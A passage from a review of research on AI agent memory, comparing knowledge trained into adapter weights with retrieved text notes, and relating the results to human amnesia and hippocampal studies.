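| All questions | 47.8% | 36.9% | 59.9% |

The self-distilled adapters beat retrieval for all eight users. They also did better at combining and applying facts, although models relying on facts stored in their weights had often failed such tests in the reversal experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did worse than retrieval, and more than half of its correct answers were refusals to answer questions about facts that had never been recorded.

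The student even beat the original model when that model had as many notes as would fit in its context, a setup that scored 51.9%. Fang and colleagues suggest that training on many phrasings averages out errors in the notes, that the student does not have to search hundreds of statements for the answer, and that the adapter retains facts that are no longer in the teacher's context. They did not test these explanations.

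Ordinary fine-tuning can also store facts, though less effectively. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A Storage-Retrieval Gap in Parametric Knowledge Graph Memory*, trained one small adapter for each of 150 films. The adapters raised the model's accuracy on new questions about details such as the director or release year from 0.7% to 25.0%, with nothing about the film in its context. An adapter for a different film did not help, even if a search rated the two films as similar, because it did not contain the answer. An agent with many such adapters would need an index of film titles to select the right one, so it would have to look up knowledge in its weights much as it looks up a record.

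### Facts that nobody recorded

An agent should also avoid making up an answer when it has none. One of Deng's questions was whether a person had ever mentioned a peanut allergy, when the backstory did not refer to one. The adapter usually confabulated, identifying only 8.7% of absent facts as absent, compared with 99.0% for retrieval. An instruction to say no when unsure closed about half of this gap, but on Llama a gap of 79 points remained.

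Deng gives two reasons. A search for something that was never recorded returns nothing relevant, which signals that the fact is missing. The weights provide no comparable signal. The adapter's training data also included no questions whose correct answer was that the subject had not come up.

Fang and colleagues showed how much the second reason matters. Their training data included questions about details that a session had not recorded, with refusals as the correct answers. In a test on ordinarily fine-tuned adapters, removing these examples reduced correct refusals from 88.4% to 0.8%. But the adapters also answered more of the answerable questions, and accuracy on facts that had changed, for example, rose from 7.1% to 21.4%. The refusal examples had evidently also made them refuse questions they could have answered.

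A model can learn to refuse without checking any memory. In Deng's data, a small program given only the wording of a question could classify the fact it concerned as present or absent with 89% accuracy. Fang and colleagues also found that the probability the self-distilled model gave to a standard refusal predicted well whether a question was answerable, but predicted no better than chance whether the model's own answer was wrong. Given Deng's result, the model may have been responding to the type of question rather than to a gap in its memory.

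Retrieval does not guarantee that a model will refuse unanswerable questions either. On LoCoMo, a second collection of long conversations, Fang and colleagues' retrieval system handled only 4.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 10.6% for the self-distilled adapter. The score rose to 73.1% when the software checked the adapter's answer against the store and had the original model answer again if the records did not support it. A system can use the store to detect that a fact is missing, but only if its instructions or software make it check.

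Deng also tried to locate the source of the confabulation within the adapter. Setting the adapter's query weights to zero in layers 21 to 35 raised recognition of absent facts from 40.3% to 73.3%, but lowered recall of present facts from 42.0% to 22.3%. The same change in earlier layers had little effect. Deng concludes that the weights that help the model recall facts also make it confabulate. A simpler possibility is that weakening the adapter makes the model less likely to claim knowledge of anything. Either way, the experiment did not separate recall from confabulation as a double dissociation would.

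### Forgetting with age

Fang and colleagues repeated their questions up to 100 sessions after each one first became answerable.

| Sessions since the question was first asked | Weights (self-distillation) | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| 20 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| 40 | 36.0% | 42.2% |
| 60 | 33.6% | 42.3% |
| 80 | 32.4% | 40.1% |
| 100 | 32.6% | 36.5% |

The weights' advantage disappeared within 20 sessions. Retrieval accuracy declined slowly, perhaps because the search had to find older notes among more alternatives, though the later rows also contain far fewer questions. When the researchers put the notes or conversations directly into the context, accuracy dropped abruptly once the relevant session no longer fitted. This happened by 40 sessions for the conversations, but not until 60 for the shorter notes.

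The weights were better for recent material and the store for old material, which is the reverse of the standard theory of consolidation, in which the hippocampus handles recent events and the slow-learning cortex retains old ones. The likely cause is catastrophic forgetting, because each adapter learned the sessions in order without enough practice on earlier ones. Replaying old answers during ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy at 100 sessions from 27% to 32% but severely damaged memory for facts that had changed. If a user had moved from Lisbon to Porto, replaying an old answer trained the adapter on Lisbon again.

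The habit of refusing lasted much longer than the facts. Over 100 sessions, the self-distilled adapters' accuracy on questions about facts never recorded, which they should refuse to answer, rose slightly from 81.7% to 88.1%, while their accuracy at combining and at generalising facts fell to zero. This resembles H.M.'s lasting skill at mirror tracing. But the comparison was unequal because every session's training contained new examples of refusals, while a particular fact might appear in only one session. The habit also did little to prevent false answers when the model forgot a fact, and the share of all its answers that contained false information rose from 33% to more than 50%.

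### A robot arm and a simulated household

The prediction is that skills are better stored in weights, but the robot study *Externalise the Memory* found a large advantage for retrieval. In its main task, a simulated arm had to come within five centimetres of a cube. A language model that could process images chose where to aim, and standard control software moved the arm. With a store of lessons and images from its own earlier attempts, the model succeeded 49.3% of the time, compared with 22% without the store. The study then trained four adapters on moves the model had made while using the store. Some adapters also learned to write out the lessons or the reasoning behind the moves.

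In the main comparison, pre-registered before training, the adapter trained with lessons and reasoning succeeded in 26 of 100 attempts without retrieval, and the adapter trained on actions alone succeeded in 25. Both had learned from memory-guided actions, so the one-point difference measures only what the written lessons and reasoning added. Neither adapter did much better than the original model without the store, although the original model's runs used different starting positions.

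The test was too small to settle the question, because a difference had to be at least about 14 points to be statistically significant. The study therefore withdrew its claim that training could transfer the memory's benefit into the weights, but did not claim to have disproved it.

Attaching the store to one of the adapters, without changing its weights, produced the 34-point gain mentioned earlier, from 15 successes to 49. The pre-registered comparison used a different adapter as the baseline and showed a gain of 23 points. In a later test, the original model succeeded 48 times with the store and no adapter, so training had added nothing detectable.

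The first move of each attempt suggests why. Without memory, the model aimed too far to one side by a similar amount from every starting position. The trained adapters reduced this bias on average, but their moves did not track the correction each position required, whereas the moves made with retrieval did. For example, if one position requires a correction of two centimetres and another requires six, a model that has learned only the average corrects by four both times and is wrong by two.

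The study concludes that average corrections can go into weights, while corrections that depend on the situation belong in the context. But weights can also hold a situation-dependent rule. The small transformer that Peng and colleagues trained learned a search procedure in its weights and produced a different answer for each new graph. The study therefore goes too far when it claims that weights can only approximate such a rule with a constant. The robot adapters may have needed more examples or more capacity.

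On a second, harder reaching task, retrieval raised success only from 14% to 20%. The uncertainty interval runs from a 4.5-point loss to a 16.4-point gain, so the result is inconclusive. The store held 100 records instead of 547, and retrieval helped mainly when the arm started close to its goal.

These tasks are also an imperfect test of skill memory. The control software carried out the movements, so the adapters only had to learn where to aim. In Stanley and Krakauer's terms, this is closer to knowing which action to choose than to the motor acuity that H.M. improved with practice.

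A broader comparison gives the prediction some support. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by the same team as the survey of agent memory, tested 11 memory methods with three models. The next table includes results for questions about long conversations, scored from 0 to 1, and for household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere.

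| Memory method | Conversation questions, 32B model | Household tasks, 32B model | Household tasks, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 22.4% | 5.7% |
| Adapter | 0.399 | 29.9% | 3.0% |
| Simple retrieval by similarity | 0.582 | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| Best method tested | 0.683 | 32.1% | 11.9% |

With the larger model, the adapter was poor at facts and close to the best method on household tasks, as the prediction implies. But with the smaller model it did worse than having no memory. There were only 134 household tasks, so the larger model's gain from the adapter was about ten more successes. The method that beat it stored short text strategies distilled from earlier attempts. On programming problems, which also require skill, the adapter reduced the larger model's success from 17.6% to 14.2%, while a simple keyword search raised it to 19.6%.

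Huang and colleagues also found that retrieving more records helped with conversation questions but hurt on household tasks, where retrieving five strategies instead of one reduced success by about seven points. The extra text may have drawn attention away from the current situation.

### How much the training recipe explains

Deng's results partly fit the prediction. On Qwen, the adapter was better at style, and retrieval was better at noticing absent facts. But the adapter also recalled more of the facts that were present. Fang and colleagues' results contradict the prediction more clearly, since their adapters recalled and applied recent facts about users better than retrieval did.

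The two studies trained their adapters very differently. Deng's adapters learned from a few questions per person, through ordinary fine-tuning and without refusals. Fang and colleagues trained on several phrasings of each fact, corrections of false statements, and refusals, and they used self-distillation. Both kinds of adapter used the same data in their tests of three model sizes, so the results show how much the training method alone could change.

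| Model size | Retrieval | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Notes placed directly in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 45.6% | 15.9% | 57.4% | 48.0% |
| 9 billion weights | 47.8% | 36.9% | 59.9% | 51.9% |
| 27 billion weights | 47.4% | 58.3% | 62.6% | 61.4% |

For the middle model, changing the training method made a difference of 23 points, almost twice the gap between retrieval and the better adapter. A researcher who tried only ordinary fine-tuning would have concluded that facts are better kept in the retrieval store. With the largest model, the training method mattered much less, and both kinds of adapter beat retrieval. The earlier failures of fine-tuning on facts are therefore as much evidence about the method and the model as about weights in general.

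Retrieval results also depend on how the system is built. The largest model did almost as well with the notes in its context as with the better adapter, so the written notes were not the problem. Retrieval probably did worse because its search often failed to include the right notes among the five it returned. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, methods that stored the same conversations as text scored from 0.452 to 0.683 with the 32-billion-weight model. Comparing one adapter with one search system therefore cannot establish whether weights or retrieved text are better for storing facts.

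There is less evidence on habits. Deng measured style on two models with one recipe, and Fang and colleagues did not measure it. *Externalise the Memory* cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues on agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which procedures worked better in the context and general lessons worked better in the weights. The robot study suggests that lessons work well in the weights when they apply in every situation. On this view, a rule such as "always save before closing" is a better candidate for training than a way of reaching for a cube, which depends on where the arm is.

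Better training has not yet solved the problem of changing facts. In a smaller test by Fang and colleagues, text-based methods correctly answered 66–69% of questions about stable facts but only 31% of those about facts that had changed. For adapters trained by ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy fell from about 30% to 8%. An outdated note is still easier to replace than an answer trained into an adapter.

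## Agents that learn in weights and context at the same time

An agent can learn in its weights and in retrieved text at the same time, although some experiments put an experience in only one of them. Matching each store to one human memory system fails most clearly when an agent learns in both. If the agent has practised a task and also has notes on it, neither store has to contain everything it learned.

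### Four kinds of experience from a phone

In *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) studied agents that operate a phone by looking at screenshots and choosing where to tap or what to type. They suspected that earlier comparisons of weights and context had disagreed because researchers stored whole recordings of past attempts, which mix several kinds of information. In their example, a recording from a weather app shows both where the search field is and that saving a city requires tapping "Add" on its preview. Fine-tuning on the whole recording teaches the agent where the search field is but loses the requirement to tap "Add".

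The researchers had each agent practise on a simulated phone with 20 applications, and kept its failures as well as its successes. Software then extracted four kinds of item:

- **Screen locations:** where a named button or field is, such as the "City management" button in the weather app.
- **Procedures:** three consecutive steps that recur within one family of tasks.
- **State facts:** conditions that must hold before an action works. For example, an answer sheet needs the right answer filled in before the agent taps "Submit".
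- **Lessons:** an action that failed in some situation, paired with one that later succeeded there.

They supplied the same items in two ways. In the first, the software compared the phone's current state with the state each item came from at every step, and added the five best matches to the prompt as notes. In the second, they trained an adapter on the items. They tested three models with seven or eight billion weights on new tasks, then repeated the experiment with real Android applications.

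On the simulated phone, storing screen locations in the weights raised success by 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for storing them as notes. Procedures helped more as notes, adding 5.2 points compared with 1.0 in the weights. State facts also helped more as notes, while lessons helped slightly more in the weights. The real applications showed the same pattern, but those results are less certain.

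If the weights were procedural memory and the notes were memory for facts, one would expect the reverse for procedures and screen locations. Whether these procedures are skills and these locations are facts is debatable, though. Three steps from one family of tasks are more like directions for an errand than like the skill of driving. A person can also know a location by habit, as when they reach for a light switch without thinking. The adapter learned locations from screenshots paired with taps, which is closer to that habit than to being able to state where something is.

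### Recurrence and dependence on the current state

Wu and colleagues explain the results by two properties that they measured before any training. The first is recurrence, r, the share of other kinds of task in the same application in which an item comes up again. The second is how far the item depends on the current state of the phone:

κ = 1 − (agreement in similar states) / (agreement in nearly identical states)

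Suppose the next step of a procedure is the same 90% of the time when two states are nearly identical, but 30% of the time when they are merely similar. Then κ is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. A button that stays in the same place in every state has a κ near zero.

The researchers fitted a simple rule to the results:

score = 11.29r − 5.73κ − 1.28

An item belongs in the weights if its score is positive and in the context if its score is negative. For state facts, r is 0.32 and κ is 0.56, so the score is 3.61 − 3.21 − 1.28, or about −0.9.

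| Kind of item | Recurrence (r) | Dependence on state (κ) | Score | Gain in weights minus gain as notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen locations | 0.39 | 0.10 | 2.52 | +4.9 points |
| Procedures | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.45 | −4.2 points |
| State facts | 0.32 | 0.56 | −0.89 | −4.1 points |
| Lessons | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.74 | +1.5 points |

The rule makes sense because a model has many chances to learn a recurring item during training, while an item that applies only in certain states is most useful when the software can supply it at the right moment. The robot experiment in *Externalise the Memory* led to a similar conclusion about corrections that depend on the situation.

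When the researchers fitted the rule to two of the models and applied it to the third, it predicted the better store in all 24 cases. But each kind of item did better in the same store for every model, so a rule that listed the four kinds would also have scored 24 out of 24. The researchers got stronger evidence by splitting the lessons and the state facts by recurrence and testing each half separately. For all three models, the half that recurred more did better in the weights and the half that recurred less did better as notes, so the better store differed even among items of the same kind.

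Repetition could also change which store was better. When Wu and colleagues put eight copies of every procedure in the training data, the gain from training on procedures rose from 1.0 point to about 4.4. The notes' lead over the weights shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, and for one model the weights did better. Practice has a similar effect on people, but the parallel is loose because human practice varies and the eight copies were identical. The result suggests that the better store for a procedure depended partly on how often training repeated it, not only on the fact that it was a procedure.

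The notes' advantage also depended on how the software retrieved them. When it chose notes by the wording of the task instead of the state of the phone, procedures lost 3.9 points of their 5.2-point advantage.

The best agent used both stores. With no experience, the three models completed an average of 19.2% of the tasks on the simulated phone. The average rose to 28.5% with every item in the notes, 28.0% with every item in the weights, and 33.2% when the rule decided which kinds of item went in each. Reversing the rule's choices lowered the average to 24.3%.

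One result resembles the way a person can follow someone else's directions but has to do their own practising. An agent gained 3.6 points from notes on procedures that a differently trained model had produced, as much as from its own. Training its weights on the other model's procedures lowered its score by 7.5 points. Training them on its own procedures raised the score by 0.9 points, mostly from practising tasks it could already do.

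### Withdrawing one store at a time

If an agent has both notes and an adapter, a tester can remove one and see what the agent can still do. This withdrawal test resembles a lesion study, except that the tester can put the missing part back. The next table shows the results for the simulated phone. The combined gains and the effect of removing the adapter are calculated from the other published figures.

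| Change in success, in percentage points | Screen locations | State facts |
|---|---|---|
| Notes only | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| Adapter only | +6.7 | +0.8 |
| Both | +6.8 | +4.3 |
| Removing the notes from the agent with both | −0.1 | −3.5 |
| Removing the adapter from the agent with both | −5.0 | +0.7 |

The notes on screen locations added 1.8 points to an agent without the adapter, but removing them from the agent with both stores would change almost nothing, because most of what they offered was already in its weights. A tester who saw only the second result might wrongly conclude that the notes had contained nothing useful. The notes on state facts remained valuable after training, because training had added little about these facts to the weights. The agent with both stores did slightly worse on state facts than the agent with notes alone, though a difference this small could be due to chance.

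The overlap can be calculated as

interaction = both − notes only − adapter only

where each term is a gain over the agent with neither. For screen locations this is 6.8 − 1.8 − 6.7 = −1.7 points. A negative interaction means that the two stores partly duplicate each other. There is no uniquely correct way to divide the duplicated 1.7 points between them, so the question of where the agent's knowledge of screen locations is has only a partial answer. At least 5.0 points depend on the weights, 0.1 on the notes, and either store can supply the rest.

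Wu and colleagues also looked for this redundancy at individual steps by replaying each step without its note and recording whether the agent acted differently. Before training, the note made a difference at 42% of steps. After the same items had been trained into the weights, this fell to 16% for screen locations and 15% for lessons. For procedures it fell less, from 33% to 22%. The fall was steepest for the items that recurred most. For the most recurrent third of screen locations, it fell from 65% to 7%, and for the least recurrent third, from 30% to 22%.

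These figures do not show that the agent had stopped using its notes, because a note that repeats what the agent would do anyway cannot change its action. Showing that would require notes that call for a different action from the one the agent would take based on its weights alone.

### When old weights and new notes disagree

Wu and colleagues created conflicts between weights and context using six applications that each exist in two versions. They trained the weights on the first version, supplied notes about the second, and tested the agents on the second. The outdated weights alone reduced success by 8.4 points, and the up-to-date notes alone raised it by 3.3 points. Agents with both did between 2.7 and 12.7 points worse than agents with only the notes, so correct instructions in the context did not cancel the outdated training.

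The researchers then examined 520 steps at which the two versions required different actions.

| What the agent did | Items that recur rarely | Items that recur often |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the new note | 52% | 43% |
| Followed the old weights | 34% | 21% |
| Did neither | 14% | 36% |

Agents were less likely to repeat the old action for items that recurred often, and much more likely to do something that was wrong in both versions. If frequent repetition had formed something like a human habit, they should have repeated the old action more often for these items, so the pattern looks more like interference between two sources. The prompt's wording may have contributed, since the standard heading above the notes described them as "for reference only" and gave priority to the current screenshot.

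Notes can also be out of date. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) cites earlier work showing that text in the context can override knowledge in the weights, which helps if the text is current and does harm if it is not. In its example, an agent reads a stored note about a user's usual airline and books that airline, although the current context shows that the user has switched. *STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 situations in which new evidence had made a stored belief invalid, and the best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. An agent with both kinds of memory needs a way to tell which information is newer, because neither store is reliably more current.

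### Training a prompt and weights together

The notes and adapters in the phone experiment came from the same practice, but the researchers prepared them separately. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) trained a model's prompt and weights together so that each could adapt to the other. They call the method Fast-Slow Training and cite complementary learning systems theory as one of its roots. Their "fast weights" are ordinary written instructions, unlike the fast weights in theories of attention.

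The weights learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem several times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. The prompts change through a program called GEPA. Training repeats this cycle:

1. GEPA tries the current prompts on a sample of problems, using the model as it is at that point. A second model, GPT-5.2, reads the attempts, diagnoses the mistakes and suggests edits to the prompts.
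2. GEPA keeps a set of four or eight prompts, chosen because different prompts do best on different problems.
3. The model makes eight attempts at each training problem, divided equally among the prompts, and the checker scores them.
4. A training step changes the weights to favour the better attempts. After six such steps, GEPA revises the prompts again.

The strength of the push towards or away from attempt i is

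Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ is the average for the eight attempts and σ is their standard deviation. If two attempts succeed and six fail, r̄ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43. Each success then gets about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. All eight attempts share one average, so the training also compares attempts made with different prompts.

The next table compares the method with reinforcement learning on the weights alone. The ceilings are estimates of where accuracy would level off, based on curves fitted to the results.

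| Task | Reduction in training steps to match the best weights-only result | Ceiling, weights only | Ceiling, prompts and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output of a program | 3.0 times fewer | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics problems | 1.4 times fewer | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| Searching for evidence about a factual claim | 3.0 times fewer | 17.3% | 25.0% |

Computing time falls by less than the number of steps, because revising the prompts takes time. On program output, there were a third as many steps but each took twice as long, so total time fell by about a third.

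Part of the advantage came from how fast text can change. In one test, a model had to find a path through a graph with 25 branches leading from the starting point, and at first it almost never succeeded. With reinforcement learning alone, it made hardly any progress for about 250 steps, because when every attempt scores zero, there is no better attempt to reinforce. With both methods, progress began at around step 50. GPT-5.2 could read where a path had gone wrong and write advice, and reinforcement learning could then use the first few successes to update the weights.

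### Drift and the ability to learn the next task

Training on one task can move a model away from its original behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues measured this drift as the KL divergence between the trained and original models' predictions. At equal accuracy, Fast-Slow Training produced up to 70% less drift than training the weights alone, presumably because the prompts carried some of the new information. It did not reduce drift on mathematics. They attribute this to the model they used for that task, which was worse at following instructions and so gained less from a prompt.

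Models that drifted less also learned new tasks better. The researchers trained models on mathematics with each method, then trained all of them on evidence searches with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model first trained only in its weights fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, while the model from Fast-Slow Training learned almost as well as one with no earlier training. When the first training was on physics instead, the difference was smaller, with 24.2% for Fast-Slow Training and 19.9% for weights-only training.

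A further experiment trained each model on evidence searches, program output and physics in turn. On program output, the second task, weights-only training reached 20.4% accuracy and Fast-Slow Training reached 40.6%. Complementary learning systems theory would suggest mixing in examples from the earlier task, but doing so left accuracy at 19.1%. The models had apparently lost some of their ability to learn, which mixing in old examples does not restore. Forgetting was apparently not the problem, since all the methods kept about 45% accuracy on the first task. Improving the prompt only once, at the start of each task, raised accuracy on program output to 34.2%.

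### A prompt and weights that need each other

Tiwari and colleagues also ran withdrawal tests. The table combines results from several of their evaluations, so the last column, calculated from the other four, is approximate.

| Task | Neither | New prompt only | New weights only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for evidence | 2.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 21.2% | About +2 points |
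| Predicting program output | 22.8% | 30.2% | 25.1% | 43.1% | About +11 points |

The interaction was negative for screen locations but positive for program output, where the prompt alone added about 7 points, the weights alone about 2, and the two together 20. More than half of that 20-point gain appeared only when both were present.

Withdrawal tests mislead in a different way here. Removing the prompt lowers accuracy by 18 points and removing the trained weights lowers it by about 13, a total of 31 points, although the whole gain was only 20. A tester who saw accuracy drop from 43.1% to 25.1% without the prompt might conclude that the weights had learned almost nothing. But the untrained weights scored far below 43.1% with a prompt optimised for them, apparently because much of what the trained weights had learned was how to use the instructions.

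The prompt and weights had also adapted to each other. In evidence searches, replacing the prompt with one optimised for the original model lowered accuracy from 21.2% to 17.9%. Optimising a prompt first and training the weights afterwards gave no advantage over training the weights alone. For program output, then, a large part of the learning depends on the combination of prompt and weights and can't be attributed to either alone. In mathematics, by contrast, the weights alone accounted for almost all of a rise from 20.0% to 47.2%.

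Tiwari and colleagues associate learning in context with declarative knowledge and learning in weights with procedural knowledge. The prompts are declarative in that people can read them and a model can quote them, but they mostly contain know-how. For example, the prompt for program output includes a warning against inventing placeholder numbers, and the prompt for evidence searches includes advice to use the exact titles of Wikipedia articles. After 650 training steps, the model still depended heavily on its prompt for program output, unlike a learner who no longer needs the instructions.

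### Weights that write advice for another model

One model can also learn in its weights and pass what it learned to another model only as text. *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to improve agents that try a task, write a reflection on what went wrong and try again. These reflections tend to be repetitive, so the agent may miss the real cause of a failure.

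The researchers asked a language model to list likely mistakes for each of several thousand programming tasks, and fine-tuned an adapter on the results. The model with this adapter is a separate module. When the agent starts a new task, the module writes a list of possible mistakes for it, and the software adds the list to the agent's prompt. In symbols, the agent's k-th attempt is

yₖ ~ P(y | θ, x, r₁ … rₖ₋₁, gₖ), where gₖ ~ P(g | θ′, x)

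Here x is the task, r₁ to rₖ₋₁ are the agent's earlier reflections, and gₖ is the text from the module, whose weights are θ′. The agent's weights, θ, never change.

Llama 3.1 8B, as the agent, solved 59.2% of a set of programming problems without reflection, 76.2% with its own reflections and 82.9% when the module's reflections were added. With a module trained on only 500 examples, it solved 81.7%. When Llama wrote the training examples itself, it solved 78.1%, more than with its own reflections alone but slightly less than a system that also retrieved solutions to similar problems (79.6%).

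Yao and colleagues report that a module with eight billion weights can also help an agent with 80 billion, but their results only partly support this. On harder programming problems, the large agent scored 62.0% with its own reflections and 61.3% with the small module's advice. It scored 63.3% when it could also retrieve earlier solutions.

The trained module affects the acting model only through the advice it puts in the prompt, so disconnecting the module and deleting the advice both remove its effect. A withdrawal test would therefore give the same result in both cases, even though the lasting change is in the module's weights and the acting model uses it only in context. If "the agent" means the whole system, it has learned in its weights, but the acting model alone has learned nothing lasting and depends on what it reads.

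The module also differs from an ordinary retrieval store because it composes new text instead of copying a record, which makes it more like human recall. It could presumably produce a warning that fits no real experience. Yao and colleagues designed it to make the advice more varied, not more accurate, reasoning that a wider range of possible diagnoses is more likely to include the right one.

### Agents that write adapters while they work

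Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory*, describe an agent that moves information from its context to its weights in the middle of a task. Their system, TMEM, works as follows:

1. The agent works normally until its context reaches a limit, such as 4,096 tokens.
2. It then writes questions and answers about what it has read, perhaps "Where does the user live?" and "Lisbon".
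3. The software briefly trains a small adapter on these pairs.
4. It deletes the text from the context, and the agent continues with the changed weights.

The adapter affects only the MLPs in the last four layers. It has two thin matrices, A and B. Before training, the software sets A to the directions in which the original weight matrix has its strongest effect, then trains only B. This gives the few available training steps a better starting point. With a smaller model, 15.4% of answers about long conversations were exactly correct, compared with 12.2% for a random A.

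The next table shows how a model with eight billion weights scored on two sets of questions about long conversations. The scores measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, and 100 is a perfect match.

| Memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | 3.5 |
| Written summary | 24.3 | 31.7 |
| Retrieval | 20.9 | 29.0 |
| Adapter written during the task | 26.8 | 41.9 |

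With a model half the size, the advantage nearly disappeared on LoCoMo, where the adapter and retrieval each scored 25.7.

The form of the training text strongly affected the score on LongMemEval-S. The smaller model scored 41.2 when trained on questions and answers, 35.4 when trained on summaries, and 10.4 when trained on the raw conversation. The agent also got better at writing useful questions and answers when Ren and colleagues rewarded it for its final results. That skill is stored in the original weights, θ, and the facts about a particular conversation in the adapter.

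The agent has "Lisbon" in its context while it reads the conversation, and only in its adapter after the software deletes the text. If the software cleared the context before updating the adapter, the fact would be lost. Moving a fact from the context to the adapter resembles consolidation in people, but it takes seconds instead of years. The agent also practises only its latest questions and answers, without mixing in older ones, so later updates could overwrite earlier facts.

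The change is in the weights but need not last, because the adapter is specific to one task. The same is true of the adapters that a hypernetwork generates from written advice.

### What happens when transfer is repeated

An agent that keeps learning would have to move experience into its weights many times. In *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with agents that answer questions by searching the web. In each round, an agent attempted tasks and another model turned the attempts into notes. The agent with the notes then served as a teacher for a copy without them, and the trained copy began the next round.

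The standard version of the method improved performance in the first round, but the gains disappeared in later rounds. Chen and colleagues identified three causes.

The first was the content of the notes. Notes about particular attempts helped briefly, and then performance fell below that of the untrained model. Notes containing general principles helped for longer. In a sample of the specific notes, 94% mentioned details of a particular question, and only 4% contained a reusable strategy. This fits the phone experiment, in which training worked best for items that recurred.

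Timing was another cause. When the teacher could see all its notes throughout a task, advice about finishing could influence it too early. By the third round, agents trained this way answered without searching in 64% of cases. This never happened when the software chose notes to suit each step.

The third cause was that the student trained on its own attempts, with the teacher correcting them. This is the standard version, and the self-distillation that worked best for storing facts about users also used it. On long web searches, however, the student often went so far off course that correcting single steps helped little. After one update, its attempts averaged 21.9 turns, compared with 4.5 for the teacher. Training the student on the teacher's successful attempts was more stable. A method that stores facts about users well in one round may therefore be a poor choice for teaching a long task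 over several rounds.

The gains lasted across the rounds tested when the method combined general principles, notes chosen for each step and the teacher's successful attempts. The experiments covered only web searches and models with four and eight billion weights, so this combination may not suit other tasks.

Repeated transfer can also damage an agent's ability to learn from text. Agents whose teacher had seen all its notes at once became worse both with and without notes. Agents that received notes suited to each step could still improve when given new notes in context. The weights determine how well an agent can use its context, so a developer who trains a lesson into the weights should check that the agent can still follow a new instruction.

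## Character and dispositions after memory loss

Most of the experiments on agents described so far measured facts and skills. Experience also shapes what people like, fear and consider right, and developers care about the equivalents in an agent, such as whether it stays honest or cautious. If the weights correspond to nondeclarative memory and the notes to declarative memory, deleting an agent's notes should resemble amnesia, and its character should survive. This prediction assumes that character survives amnesia in people and that an agent's character is in its weights.

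### Preferences without a remembered cause

The psychologist Édouard Claparède once hid a pin between his fingers and shook hands with an amnesic patient. According to *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing*, she was later reluctant to shake his hand, although she did not specifically remember the pinprick.

Johnson, Kim and Risse (1985), in *Do alcoholic Korsakoff's syndrome patients acquire affective reactions?*, studied this kind of learning by comparing patients with Korsakoff's syndrome to alcoholic and nonalcoholic people of similar age and education. Everyone heard some unfamiliar melodies and, five minutes later, said how much they liked those melodies and some new ones. Hearing a melody before increased the patients' preference for it as much as it did the other participants', although the patients were much worse at recognising which melodies they had heard.

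In a second experiment, the same people saw photographs of two men and read invented biographies that made one a "good guy" and the other a "bad guy". About 20 days later, the patients recalled almost nothing from the biographies, but 78% of them preferred the good man, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their ratings of the men were less extreme than those of the comparison groups, perhaps because people with intact memories also used the facts they remembered.

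Tranel and Damasio (1993), in *The Covert Learning of Affective Valence*, studied a patient called Boswell, who had lost the entire medial temporal lobe on both sides and some connected cortex. He had severe difficulty learning any facts, including faces, yet he came to associate new people with how pleasantly or unpleasantly they had treated him. Squire's reviews connect emotional learning with the amygdala, but Boswell had lost his, so this kind of learning does not require it. The evidence comes from this one man. Tranel and Damasio argue that only such a severe case can show the effect clearly, because other people's factual memories would influence their answers.

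A mood can also outlast the memory of what caused it. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, showed sad and happy film clips to five patients with damage to both hippocampi. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* describes the results. In a memory test five to ten minutes later, five healthy people remembered six to eight times as many details as the patients. The patients' feelings still lasted at least half an hour. One woman remembered no details of the sad clips but stayed sad for well over half an hour.

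The patients even stayed sad longer than the healthy group. Feinstein suggested that they could not deal with a feeling they could not explain. Merel Kindt, who studies fear memories, objected that the team could easily have tested this by telling the patients why they were sad. *Feelings Without Memory in Alzheimer Disease* (Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel, 2014) repeated the study with 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease. *Discover* reports that four of them could recall nothing about the sad films. All four were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad half an hour later.

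A mood that lasts half an hour may just be a bodily state that has not worn off. The preference for the good man is better evidence of a disposition, because it lasted for weeks and affected a choice. *Like a rolling stone*, a paper on psychotherapy with people who have profound amnesia, argues that this ability to learn the emotional value of experiences helps them form and keep relationships.

### Moral judgement after hippocampal damage

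Moral judgement may depend more on the hippocampus. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave 50 short scenarios to five men with hippocampal damage and 11 healthy men. In 13 of the scenarios, a harmful act would bring about a greater good. In one, a submarine captain must decide whether to shoot a dying crew member so that the others have enough oxygen to survive.

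The patients approved of harming one person to save several 34% of the time, compared with 65% for the healthy men. They answered the other scenarios normally. They had not lost their basic decency, and all of them rejected acts such as abandoning an injured man to protect a car's leather seats.

Most of the patients said they went by gut feeling and did not picture the difficult scenarios in particular detail, whereas the healthy men imagined them vividly and considered the future benefits. McCormick and colleagues suggest that hippocampal damage weakens the ability to imagine a scene and its consequences, so the emotional reaction dominates. If so, the change came from losing an ability that memory shares with imagination rather than from losing particular memories.

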